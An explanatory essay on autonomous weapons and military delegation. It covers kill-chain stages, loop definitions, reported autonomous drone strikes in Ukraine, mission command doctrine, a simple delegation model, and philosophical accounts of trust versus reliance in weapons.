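# Autonomous weapons and commanders' trust in delegated military decisions

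## What commanders delegate, and to which systems

Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They are part of a wider change in military decision-making, in which software also finds objects on the battlefield, ranks them as possible targets and steers munitions towards them. Armed forces already depend on delegation, though until recently they delegated almost entirely to humans. To delegate is to give another person or a system the authority to make a decision within set limits, while remaining answerable for having done so.

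Commanders delegate out of practical necessity. A brigade commander may have several thousand soldiers spread across tens of kilometres, and cannot see what each platoon sees, let alone approve each shot. Reports arrive late or wrong, radios fail, and the enemy tries to mislead them. So captains, pilots and gun crews make most decisions about force on the commander's behalf, and the commander trusts them to decide roughly as he or she would have wanted. Whether a machine can fill the same role depends first on what exactly the commander delegates.

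### Command and control

Command and control are different jobs, though soldiers speak of them as one. The US Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) is named after the practice of stating a mission's purpose and leaving subordinates to work out how to achieve it. It defines command as the authority a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. This authority carries responsibility and belongs to an individual, not a headquarters. Control means regulating forces so that they accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent, a short statement of the mission's purpose and desired end state. In practice, this means directing people, hearing back from them and correcting course.

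A colonel exercises command when she orders a battalion to hold a river crossing. Her staff officers exercise control on her behalf when they follow the battalion on a map, see that one company has strayed into a neighbouring unit's area, and radio it to turn back.

Much of control is information work, which computers are well suited to. The US Department of Defense was studying automated data processing for command in the 1960s, and in the 1980s its research agency began a decade-long programme meant to produce AI "battle management" systems (E-International Relations, 2022).

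Under Army doctrine, a commander may delegate authority but remains responsible to the level above. A colonel can therefore let a captain or, technically, a drone pick a target, and is accountable either way. Only with the captain does a second person also answer for the choice.

The doctrine leaves commanders to judge how much control a situation needs and to adjust it when they expect patchy communications. The colonel can leave a human company alone in the morning and call it every ten minutes in the afternoon, but she cannot change her level of control over a weapon without a radio link once it has launched.

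### One attack, step by step

Militaries call the sequence from noticing a target to checking the damage the "kill chain". They divide it in various ways, and one version has six steps: find, identify, track, decide, engage and assess. A brigade might follow these steps to destroy an enemy armoured vehicle some kilometres behind the front.

The first step is finding the target, which used to be the job of a scout with binoculars or an analyst watching hours of drone footage. Software can now search that footage, along with signals from other sensors, and flag anything that looks like a vehicle.

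The next step is identification, where a person asks what the object is and whether the law permits an attack on it. International humanitarian law, the body of rules that governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. Software only compares what the sensors pick up with a stored "target profile", such as the shape, speed or infrared signature of a military vehicle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law, argues in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) that the signs that a person is surrendering, wounded or taking part in the fighting depend heavily on context and can change quickly. Vehicles are easier to identify, but a tank whose crew has just surrendered may still match the profile. An error at this step produces a false positive, a person or object wrongly identified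 as a lawful target.

Tracking means following the vehicle as it moves. An operator can do this by hand with a camera, but jamming often cuts the link between operator and drone. Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine vision have been able to stay locked on a target after losing the signal for two years, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

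A person deciding whether to strike a vehicle weighs the military value of destroying it against the civilian harm the strike might cause, considers precautions and picks a weapon. Software can help by collecting information about civilians near the target, or by recommending the munition and method of attack likely to do them least harm. Weighing military value against civilian harm requires both facts and judgement about the mission's purpose, and the quality of a software recommendation depends on the information used to produce it.

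Engagement is the strike itself. An operator may fly the drone all the way to the target or let software take over for the last seconds. Soldiers call the second option last-mile autonomy. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

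Finally, somebody assesses whether the vehicle is out of action, whether the strike hurt anyone else, and whether to strike again. Software can help by comparing images from before and after the strike. But a drone with no radio link can't send pictures back, so the brigade must wait for another sensor to pass over or for someone to reach the wreckage.

The consequences of an error depend on where in this chain it occurs. A vehicle that the software misses at the first step survives, but if the software misidentifies one at the second, good tracking and accurate guidance will deliver the warhead to the wrong object.

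### Advice, semi-autonomy and autonomy

The systems used in such an attack differ in how many of these steps they perform, and above all in whether a person or the system selects the target.

A decision support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, but formally leaves the decision to a person. The best-known examples are Lavender and The Gospel. According to +972 Magazine and the Guardian, Israel uses them to generate and rank targets for human approval. The Israel Defense Forces reject that account and told the Guardian, as the Hindustan Times notes, that they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. They describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

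The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This roughly corresponds to having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each engagement. One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives on it. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online forum Just Security, operators largely piloted the earlier versions by hand and gave up control only for the final dive, when the munition could pursue the selected target even if the data link dropped.

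An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons, and the ICRC define the term in almost the same words. The ICRC explains in a separate position paper that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The commander who launches such a weapon still chooses the area, the hour of launch and the kind of object to attack, but delegates the remaining decisions to the weapon.

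Some autonomous weapons keep a human on the loop, meaning a person can watch and stop the weapon but need not approve each engagement. Missile defences on warships can work this way. The system detects and engages incoming missiles by itself, because they arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, but the crew can halt it. When the human is out of the loop, no one supervises the weapon or approves its engagements. This arguably describes Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters without further instruction since the early 1990s. Autonomy in this sense predates the current wave of AI and does not require it, since air-defence systems generally run on simple rules. A drone that uses machine learning only to navigate is not an autonomous weapon.

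Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that the three loop positions are not agreed legal categories, and the same hardware can move between them. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the aircraft can carry out a whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on its engineering and partly on whether its users choose to let it act.

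Even the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is open to argument, because an operator may select a group of targets instead of a single one. The Pentagon's own example is a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a Just Security scenario, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is debatable whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A person selected the formation but not the individual tanks, and the drones cannot reliably identify which tanks belonged to it. The weapon may therefore have stopped being semi-autonomous during the flight, even though its software did not change.

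### Where advice becomes decision

All these definitions focus on the moment when someone or something decides to strike a particular object. E-International Relations disputes this focus, arguing that decisions are outputs of a process and that armies already treat them this way. US doctrine, for example, has a formal "Military Decision-Making Process" with its own stages. If software takes part in the earlier stages, it affects the result before anyone approves it.

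In a hypothetical example, sensors over a brigade's sector detect 400 vehicles in a day. Software ranks them and shows the top 20 to the commander, who studies each one carefully, approves 12 and rejects 8. She has exercised judgement over only those 20 vehicles, although on paper she has decided everything. The ranking has excluded the other 380 from her review, including perhaps the one she would most have wanted to hit. It has also framed her judgement of the 20 she did see, since each was already marked as a likely target when it reached her screen.

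Timing works in the same way. Army and Marine Corps planners identify "decision points", moments in an operation when they expect the commander to make a key decision. They list these in a decision support matrix, in effect a spreadsheet that links events on the ground to courses of action worked out in advance. For example, if the enemy's reserve crosses a certain road, the commander either commits her own reserve or pulls back. Someone has to judge from many partial and sometimes deceptive reports whether the reserve has crossed. If software makes that judgement, it will in effect determine when the commander decides and which options she is given, even though she alone gives the order.

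Filtering information does not by itself take a decision away from a commander. Human staffs have always done it. An intelligence officer who picks which reports reach the colonel shapes her decisions as surely as any algorithm, and she is still in command. But she can ask him why a report was missing from the morning briefing, and over months she learns what he tends to overlook. She may be unable to do either with an opaque ranking, which also covers far more material than any officer could. A system's influence can also be beneficial. The ICRC, though critical of autonomous weapons, accepts that careful use of decision support may help commanders comply with the law, for instance by bringing together online information about where civilians are.

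A commander can delegate much of a decision without ever deciding to do so. Installing a tool that ranks targets looks like a routine equipment purchase, whereas launching an autonomous weapon is a visible act.

### What is in use in 2026

Both sides in Ukraine routinely use last-mile autonomy. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that, by its own count, successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The figure concerns guidance, and the ministry also said that a human decides whether to use the technology. Ship defences of the kind described earlier are also in service. In August an ICRC official told reporters that autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield and in broader environments than before (Al-Monitor, 2026).

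Evidence that a weapon chose its own target in an attack is much scarcer. The best-documented case is a Russian drone strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Operators had sent the drones towards a petrol station. Investigators who examined the wreckage found cameras, no antennas for communicating with an operator, and an unencrypted minicomputer that held code for the objects the software had been trained to attack. They concluded that the software had most likely picked out the station's propane tanks, which the drone missed. The wreckage is strong evidence that no pilot was in control, but the exact target is an inference. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and other coverage rest on one New York Times investigation, which drew on Ukrainian officers and specialists.

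The evidence for other cases is weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his drones killed Russian soldiers without human direction in a 2024 trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. He said that the drones had no video feed or other link and that his company had not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed, which seems right because it comes from the manufacturer and there is no footage. A 2021 United Nations report included an earlier case from Libya involving the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, but the manufacturer disputes that the weapon was autonomous.

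A drone with last-mile autonomy and a drone that selects its own target can share the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final choice, and an observer on the ground can see neither.

The United States is investing heavily in autonomous systems. In October, according to the US Air Force, an F-22 pilot gave high-level tactical directives to an uncrewed YFQ-44A jet in flight, and the jet's software carried them out. The Air Force describes the YFQ-44A as semi-autonomous. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, in The Straits Times, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The command was still taking shape two months later, when Pentagon officials issued a memo setting near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo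 sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). As of July, Just Security knew of no report that American forces had deployed offensive weapons that select targets without human supervision, though the Pentagon had not said outright that it had none.

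## Trust between commanders and subordinates

Any machine that makes decisions for a commander takes over work that human subordinates already do, so trust between soldiers is the natural comparison. Western armies mostly organise that trust through mission command, which developed when battles became too large and fast for one general to direct.

### From Moltke to the current US manual

After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena in 1806, reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst began rebuilding the Prussian army. According to the US Army's 2019 manual, they realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, based his method of command on this. He believed that no plan was reliable beyond the first clash with the main enemy force, so commanders should issue only the most essential orders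 and leave the tactics to people on the spot. He thought a general who kept intervening took over others' work, made them worse at it, and took on too many tasks to finish his own. The German army wrote Moltke's ideas into its regulations in 1888.

American officers call this method *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", and treat it as the ancestor of mission command. But the historians Robert Citino and Ricardo Herrera, cited in *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence* (Fazekas, 2023), argue that the *Auftragstaktik* pictured in American doctrine never existed. When German documents of the period discussed command, they used the phrase "independence of subordinate commanders" instead. The US Army based its version largely on studies of how German officers had fought on the Eastern Front in the Second World War, and officially adopted the term "mission command" in 2003.

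In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, instructing him to break up the main Confederate army in his path and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant left Sherman free to decide how to do this, but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman replied within a week, restating the aim in his own words and adding that he would keep the Confederates too busy to send troops against Grant. Grant could see from the reply that Sherman had understood him.

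By 2012 the Army was using "mission command" to mean a foundation of its operations, a method of command, and a category of staff work and equipment. Fazekas describes the confusion this caused. In its 2019 manual, the Army dropped the extra meanings and defined mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The words "appropriate to the situation" leave room for tight control. A helicopter landing needs exact timing between several units, whereas pursuing a retreating enemy gives subordinates many chances to act on their own.

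NATO describes mission command as centralised intent with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, argues that this can be an empty idea, since subordinates carry out the orders even in Russia's rigid system. The article takes mission command to mean that only the intent should come from the centre and that subordinates should decide as much of the rest as they can.

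### The seven principles, and what trust does

The manual lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

A colonel orders a captain to hold a bridge until evening, so that the enemy cannot reach the brigade's supply column on the near side of the river. This is a mission order, because it gives him a task and a reason but doesn't tell him where to put his machine guns. Her main intent is to keep the supply column safe. In the afternoon the enemy starts to wade across at a ford two kilometres downstream. If the captain stays at the bridge, he obeys the order but doesn't achieve its purpose. Disciplined initiative here means sending part of his company to the ford and telling the colonel when he can. To judge the move well, he must be competent and share her understanding of the ground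 and the wider plan. The colonel has accepted the risk that he will misjudge it and lose the bridge.

The manual defines mutual trust as confidence shared by commanders, their soldiers and the forces alongside them that each is reliable and competent. A colonel must trust a captain to act sensibly, and the captain must trust the colonel to back him if he acts in good faith. The commander of the neighboring company must also trust the captain, or she will hold back her own troops until somebody explains why his are moving.

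While the radio works, the colonel can supervise the captain and correct him. Once it fails, she has to trust his judgement and his understanding of her purpose. The same is true when the radio works but events move faster than orders. Under the doctrine, subordinates in these situations have a duty to act, not just permission. They should consider whether the gain is worth disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. But if they can't decide whether to call headquarters or seize a fleeting opportunity, they should seize it, provided it fits the commander's intent.

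The Army's favourite illustration of subordinates' initiative is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small bands cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they found instead of spending hours regrouping. The defenders took each band for a large force, and their most exaggerated reports put the attackers at ten times their real number. The example shows what initiative can achieve when control collapses, but doctrine writers chose it because it ended well, so it is little guide to how often such improvisation fails.

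Commanders still have to check on their subordinates and give them direction. The manual advises them to issue mission orders in training, where mistakes have less serious consequences, so that each side learns what to expect of the other.

### Why delegation pays

Economists have a standard model of delegation, which Bengt Holmström developed and Wouter Dessein extended. In it, a superior either makes the decision herself with poor information or hands it to a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different.

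Suppose the colonel must set the time of a dawn attack. The right moment is when the fog lifts in front of the enemy's trenches, which only the captain at the front can see. The colonel's best guess from headquarters is 06:00, and the right moment varies around that guess with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The model measures loss as the square of the error, so an attack 20 minutes off causes four times the loss of one 10 minutes off. If the colonel orders the attack for 06:00, her expected loss is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, or 100.

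If she lets the captain choose the timing, the uncertainty about the fog disappears, because he can see it. But he is more cautious than she would like and always waits an extra 4 minutes. Her loss is 4² = 16, and she should delegate.

Now suppose that she has never worked with this captain. She still expects him to be 4 minutes late on average, but he may turn out to be far more timid than that, or reckless enough to attack early. If his divergence from her wishes has a standard deviation of 12 minutes, her expected loss is

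(average divergence)² + (variance of the divergence) = 4² + 12² = 160.

That is worse than 100, so she should fix the time herself. The captain's average divergence is the same as before, and he still sees the fog perfectly, but her uncertainty about him is enough to make delegation the worse choice. Even if his average divergence were zero, delegating would still give a loss of 144. With an average divergence of 4 minutes, she should delegate only if the standard deviation is below about 9 minutes.

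A superior should delegate when the expected square of the subordinate's divergence is smaller than the variance of the facts the superior cannot see.

Holmström's version also lets the superior set limits. The colonel might allow an attack at any time between 05:45 and 06:20. This rules out the captain's worst choices, but it forces a bad one if the fog does not lift until 06:40. A commander's intent, which limits a subordinate's initiative, involves the same trade-off.

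The commander could instead ask the captain to report on the fog and then decide for herself. Dessein found that delegation often works better than this when the two people's aims are fairly close. If the captain expects her to correct for his caution, he has a reason to shade his report, and she loses some of the information she asked for. In battle, asking also takes time and requires a working radio.

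The model leaves out a good deal, including captains' own mistakes in reading fog, which add to the loss from delegating. Squared minutes can measure the error of attacking slightly late, but not that of firing on the wrong people, which isn't a matter of degree. Still, the calculation explains why a commander might sensibly refuse to delegate to a brilliant stranger but delegate freely to a mediocre officer she has known for years.

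### What soldiers' trust rests on

Much of military life, starting with shared training, makes soldiers more predictable to one another. Officers who have studied the same doctrine and practised the same drills tend to interpret situations similarly, which gives them some basis for trust before they meet. They often need that trust in large-scale combat, where units move between commands at short notice and the manual tells commanders to assume a basic level of competence in formations new to them.

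Known competence also strengthens trust. A colonel who has watched a captain run a dozen exercises has some idea of how he behaves when tired and short of information. *Toward a Theory of Human-AI Co-Learning and Trustworthiness* (Diedrich, Riccio and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of how soldiers form such judgements. In one study of aspiring officers, those whose peers thought them less competent also got worse ratings for character and trust. In another, recruits in basic training rated one another on observable conduct, such as whether they turned up prepared or admitted a fault when doing so put them at a disadvantage. These ratings were related to trust and to how well recruits handled ethical decision-making scenarios. Peer ratings are imperfect evidence, because a popular recruit may score well on everything, but they suggest that soldiers build trust largely from small, everyday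 observations.

Competence alone does not sustain trust. Diedrich and colleagues expect trust to erode in a platoon leader who completes every mission by driving his soldiers to breaking point. Breaches of integrity are especially damaging, and are harder to repair when people blame the person rather than the circumstances. A captain who lies about where his patrol went casts doubt on every report he has sent, whereas one who misreads a map can improve with practice.

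The commander also needs to know that the subordinate has understood her intent. Grant tested this by asking for Sherman's plan. The manual recommends that commanders write the intent themselves, in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Where possible, they should deliver it face to face so that subordinates can ask questions. Commanders have to check deliberately that even human subordinates have understood, and whether a machine could understand intent in this sense is a separate question.

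Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, so trust between them involves more than expecting obedience. This duty protects the commander as well as the potential victims. If a colonel orders a captain to shell a building that the captain can see is full of families, the colonel depends on the captain to refuse. In a 2024 thesis summarised by the US Army's training command, Dash Dalrymple argues that delegating such decisions to AI could remove this check.

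A captain who must explain his decision to a colonel has a reason to take care. The colonel remains responsible for the result, though command responsibility in law is a separate matter. But fear of blame can make people passive. If every mistake damages a career, the safest course is to wait for instructions, and mission command stops working because it depends on subordinates using their own judgment.

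Finally, superiors support trust by accepting honest mistakes. American field regulations from 1941 warned that inaction and missed opportunities would earn harsher censure than an error of judgement. The current manual tells commanders to support subordinates who make good-faith mistakes, though it gives this instruction for training, before a unit goes into combat. Subordinates who have seen a commander accept such mistakes are more willing to act when they cannot reach her.

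### A trusted report that was wrong

Most of these supports were in place during an incident in Afghanistan that still went wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009, when he commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force. Three platoons had landed on a high ridge in darkness to hunt enemy fighters. Twenty hours into the twenty-seven-hour fight, the force had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge.

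Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers, watching through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Since every source agreed, he trusted his men and authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

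He had good grounds to trust the men. They were highly trained, he knew them, and they had every reason to be careful. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone lied or disregarded his intent. In the delegation model's terms, their aims barely diverged from his. The loss occurred because the people closest to the facts misread them, a possibility the simple model leaves out.

The agreement between his sources may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each of three sources mistakes friend for enemy one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only one time in a thousand. But if the first report leads the other two sources to expect an enemy, all three may be wrong nearly one time in ten. The platoon had already heard from the intercepts that fighters were approaching, and anyone who then saw figures moving through smoke would tend to take them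 for fighters. Ramos does not say this happened, so it is only a plausible explanation.

A commander's trust can fit the evidence available at the time and still end in error. Caution is fair in general, because a sniper who is reliable on a range may be less so after twenty hours of fighting at altitude, and one could argue that the commander should have discounted the reports for that reason. But a commander who refused to act on three agreeing reports from elite troops could hardly act at all, and delay under fire also gets people killed.

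Ramos thinks that AI which fused sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting it make the lethal decision in close ground combat, where he believes context and intent matter too much. His case supports the first point better than the second, because human judgement failed despite air support, radios and excellent troops. The argument for keeping humans in charge therefore has to rest on something other than their accuracy. Part of it may be that Ramos immediately took responsibility for the decision, which gave his commander a reason to keep trusting his word even after his judgement had failed.

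### Preaching trust and practising supervision

This account may describe Army doctrine better than Army practice. General Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, said in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", and that some saw a large gap between what should happen and what did. Senior leaders blamed years of mandatory training that left junior leaders few chances to lead. The 2019 manual was partly an attempt to close the gap, but clearer wording alone cannot free up captains' time or make colonels more patient.

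The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) attributes the tendency towards control to a military culture that prizes technology and efficiency, and to higher headquarters' growing ability to see operations. It also describes declining trust within the institution. Benjamin Daniels, an Air Force captain writing in a US Army special operations journal in 2025, puts more weight on curiosity and hubris, as when a senior officer watches a distant operation, thinks he would do it differently, and steps in. Daniels wants superiors to check their own orders first, because the fault may be theirs if they never made the goal or the limits clear. He accepts that they should intervene when they have vital intelligence that the subordinate lacks.

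Most of this evidence is testimony from officers who want more delegation, and none of it measures how often superiors interfere or with what results. Townsend's admission deserves more weight because he had little to gain from saying publicly that his own soldiers doubted official doctrine. Close supervision also isn't always hypocritical. Under the delegation model, a colonel who has just received a captain she doesn't know is right to supervise him closely. But this also stops her from learning what he can do, so she stays uncertain about him and never finds a reason to give him more freedom.

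### Whether AI will centralise command

Predictions that computers would end mission command are decades old. In 1996 an American writer on armour said that it would die "with the last non-digital company command". AI has revived the worry, because it can turn large amounts of drone video and sensor data into a picture that a general can take in at a glance.

Captain Stephanie Albanese warned in a 2025 paper, according to the US Army's summary, that once AI delivers the same information to every level at the same moment, a senior commander no longer depends on the officer at the front to know what is happening and may bypass him for speed. Major Salvatore Corrado described in a thesis from the same year how this damages trust. When a subordinate uses his initiative and departs slightly from what his superiors expected, they see it live on a screen and feel compelled to intervene, and over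 time he stops making such decisions. Captain Esther Yoon argued in a 2021 paper that when networks link every platform to one operations centre, responsibility spreads across a large staff and individuals become reluctant to take risks.

The delegation model shows why the colonel can be tempted to bypass the captain, and can even be right to do so. Suppose a drone feed lets her watch the fog herself, and the standard deviation of her estimate falls from 10 minutes to 3. Her expected loss from deciding is then 9, less than the 16 she loses through the captain's caution, so she should take the decision back.

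But the feed may make her overestimate how much she knows. It shows the fog but may not show that half the captain's men are still struggling through a ditch. If her true standard deviation is 8 minutes, her loss from deciding is 64, and taking over makes the expected result four times worse. Daniels makes a similar point when he complains that headquarters judges quickly without a feel for the situation on the ground.

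The opposing view is that AI can equip subordinates to decide. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose that units in the field send up detailed data, that software organise it, and that each unit receive back only a short selection relevant to it. They cite research in which decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. Their opening scene shows a Ukrainian intelligence officer near Bakhmut whose system has tagged thousands of targets that day but shows him one alert that matters, a suspected armoured column three kilometres to the north. They also report that the US military's Maven Smart System cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to under a minute.

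In the model, tools like these help by reducing the captain's own errors. If his misreading of the fog adds 50 to the loss, the total loss from delegating to him is 66. Software that cuts that 50 to 10 lowers the total to 26, which strengthens the case for leaving the decision with him.

Matei and Reed give good evidence that AI can process information faster, but speed doesn't settle who gets to decide. In their own scene, the officer requests a strike rather than ordering one. Their proposal also fits poorly with mission command, the doctrine they want to support. Mission command depends on spreading information to the lowest possible level so that subordinates can see when a plan no longer fits, whereas a filtered feed shows them what someone else, or some software, selected as relevant. A captain at a bridge, for example, needs to hear about a ford even if his order does not mention it.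 Matei and Reed also acknowledge that the new visibility may tempt senior officers to supervise every tactical decision closely.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* says commanders should adjust centralisation as an operation unfolds, tightening control to coordinate a large attack and then releasing it. It expresses the hope that Western armies, with their tradition of delegation, will use AI to empower subordinates. That looks optimistic, given how many officers doubt that the tradition is practised. The paper also cites the French army's observation that centralising digital tools can slow or discourage initiative. Earlier networks already encouraged the habits behind the fear that AI will centralise command, while the more hopeful view is mostly about how armies could design and use new networks.

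Enemy jamming complicates the choice of whether to delegate. Daniels argues that commanders had constant connection in the campaigns after 2001 but will not have it on future battlefields. A headquarters that takes decisions back whenever it has good information will have to return them when jamming cuts its communications, to captains who have had little practice in making them.

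## Whether a weapon can be trusted or only relied on

Soldiers say they trust their rifles, their radios and one another, but most philosophers who have written about trust think the word means something different when it is applied to people rather than equipment. The difference matters in practice to a commander because it affects how much she can leave to a weapon once she can no longer supervise it.

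### Reliance and trust

Relying on a person or thing means acting on the expectation that it will perform as predicted, as a colonel does when sending a tank across a bridge. Trust is reliance under uncertainty in which the person trusting also expects the other to be competent and, on richer accounts, to be guided by the truster's purposes.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, whereas merely relying on them may mean depending on their habits, fear or greed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not let down.

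Baier also tied trust to discretion. In her analysis, to trust someone is to let them use some judgement in looking after something one cares about. Even a child taking a letter to the corner mailbox needs some discretion. If the mailbox is sealed, as mailboxes in Washington have been on Inauguration Day, the parent trusts the child to bring the letter home instead of leaving it on the ledge. The captain whose enemy starts crossing at a ford instead of the bridge must also use judgement. Discretion has limits, and a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped them, even if she meant well.

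Goodwill is an imperfect basis for trust in armies, since a captain may dislike his colonel and still hold the bridge. The philosopher Katherine Hawley based trust on commitment instead. On her account, which *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* quotes and then amends, you trust someone to do a task if you believe she is committed to doing it and you rely on her to keep that commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and leaves the rest for others. They may come to rely on the leftovers, but they have no reason to feel betrayed if there are none one day, because he never committed to feeding them. Commitments can be implicit or come with a role, and an officer's role brings many.

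Hawley also imagined two armed strangers meeting in a Wild West desert where nobody has promised to spare anyone. Each can predict whether the other will shoot, but neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. On Hawley's view, a colonel is in much the same position with a drone, because the colonel can predict what it will do but it has made no commitment to her.

The amendment to Hawley's definition concerns people who trust without relying. Ethel may fully trust Alice's promise to water her plants and still ask Alistair, because he needs a reason to leave the house. Likewise, a commander who keeps a human approval step because her orders require it does not necessarily distrust the weapon.

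Some writers use "trust" more loosely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner recognises a "predictive" trust, which consists of reliance plus the belief that things will turn out as expected. Someone can trust a machine in this sense, and if it fails they can reasonably feel disappointed but never betrayed. RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly defines trust in military AI as a set of expectations about its behaviour, without reference to intention or morality.

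Ordinary speakers use the word "trust" even more loosely. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) note that one critic has called trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". They also cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows how people treat AI, but not whether AI deserves to be treated that way. A soldier who thinks of a weapon as a comrade may expect it to notice things it has no means of detecting.

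### Roff and Danks on autonomous weapons

In slides titled *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Heather Roff and David Danks apply the distinction to war by separating "thin" from "thick" trust. Thin trust means knowing what something will do in familiar conditions. Thick trust means knowing why it acts, and so being able to predict what it would do in conditions new to both parties. Soldiers need only thin trust in equipment, but they need thick trust in one another because training cannot cover every situation that arises in battle.

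The weapons Roff and Danks considered can recognise changes in their surroundings and make plans that reach beyond the immediate goal. They thought such weapons would probably exist in the near future. Such a weapon adapts too much for thin trust, and soldiers have no access to reasons that would support thick trust. The weapon may not even have reasons in the human sense. Paradoxically, more autonomy therefore leads to less trust.

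In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of a robot he tells to clear a room of hostile forces. He doesn't know in advance how it will move through the room, and may not know what it will classify as hostile.

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, concluded that existing ways of buying, training with and deploying weapons gave soldiers no way to develop the trust they needed. They proposed three changes, which armies could combine. A specialist soldier could act as the weapon's handler. The whole unit could train with the weapon, from boot camp or on low-stakes missions. A new development and purchasing process could ensure that everyone involved understood the system and its uses.

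This pessimism applies less to many weapons already in service. A drone that seeks out radar transmitters makes no elaborate plans, so commanders may need only thin trust to use it.

### The argument against trusting weapons

These ideas support a short argument for restricting what commanders delegate to machines:

1. A commander who delegates open-ended decisions about killing needs grounds for thinking that the delegate grasps her purposes.
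2. A machine offers predictable behaviour at best.
3. She should therefore delegate to machines only tasks for which prediction is enough.

The first premise holds as a claim about evidence. One might object that a commander needs the right results, not understanding for its own sake, and a weapon that did the right thing at every ford would indeed serve her as well as a captain who knew why the bridge mattered. But she would have to know beforehand that it would do the right thing, and no test programme includes the fords that nobody thought of. Knowing a captain's reasons lets her use what she has seen of him to predict how he will act in new situations. The premise would weaken if engineers found another way to show how a system behaves in conditions they had not foreseen.

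The second premise may overestimate machines. Danks told Increment that AI researchers are good at building systems that work in particular contexts, but that these systems do not necessarily recognise when the context has changed. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's software read it as a speed limit sign, and Danks expects adversaries to look hard for the military equivalent. Such an attack would not require breaking into the weapon's computer.

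It may be too harsh to say that a weapon can only be relied on, never trusted. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on psychologists who found that people use "trust" to cover four qualities: being reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. One weapon might hit vehicles reliably but never check for civilians nearby. Another might strike less often because its designers made it hold back when the target is unclear. Wood thinks that if the second weapon held back in unclear cases throughout long and varied testing, soldiers could reasonably call it capable, reliable and even, with some awkwardness, ethical, although nobody could see how it reached its decisions. He points out that people trust other humans, whose decision-making is also opaque.

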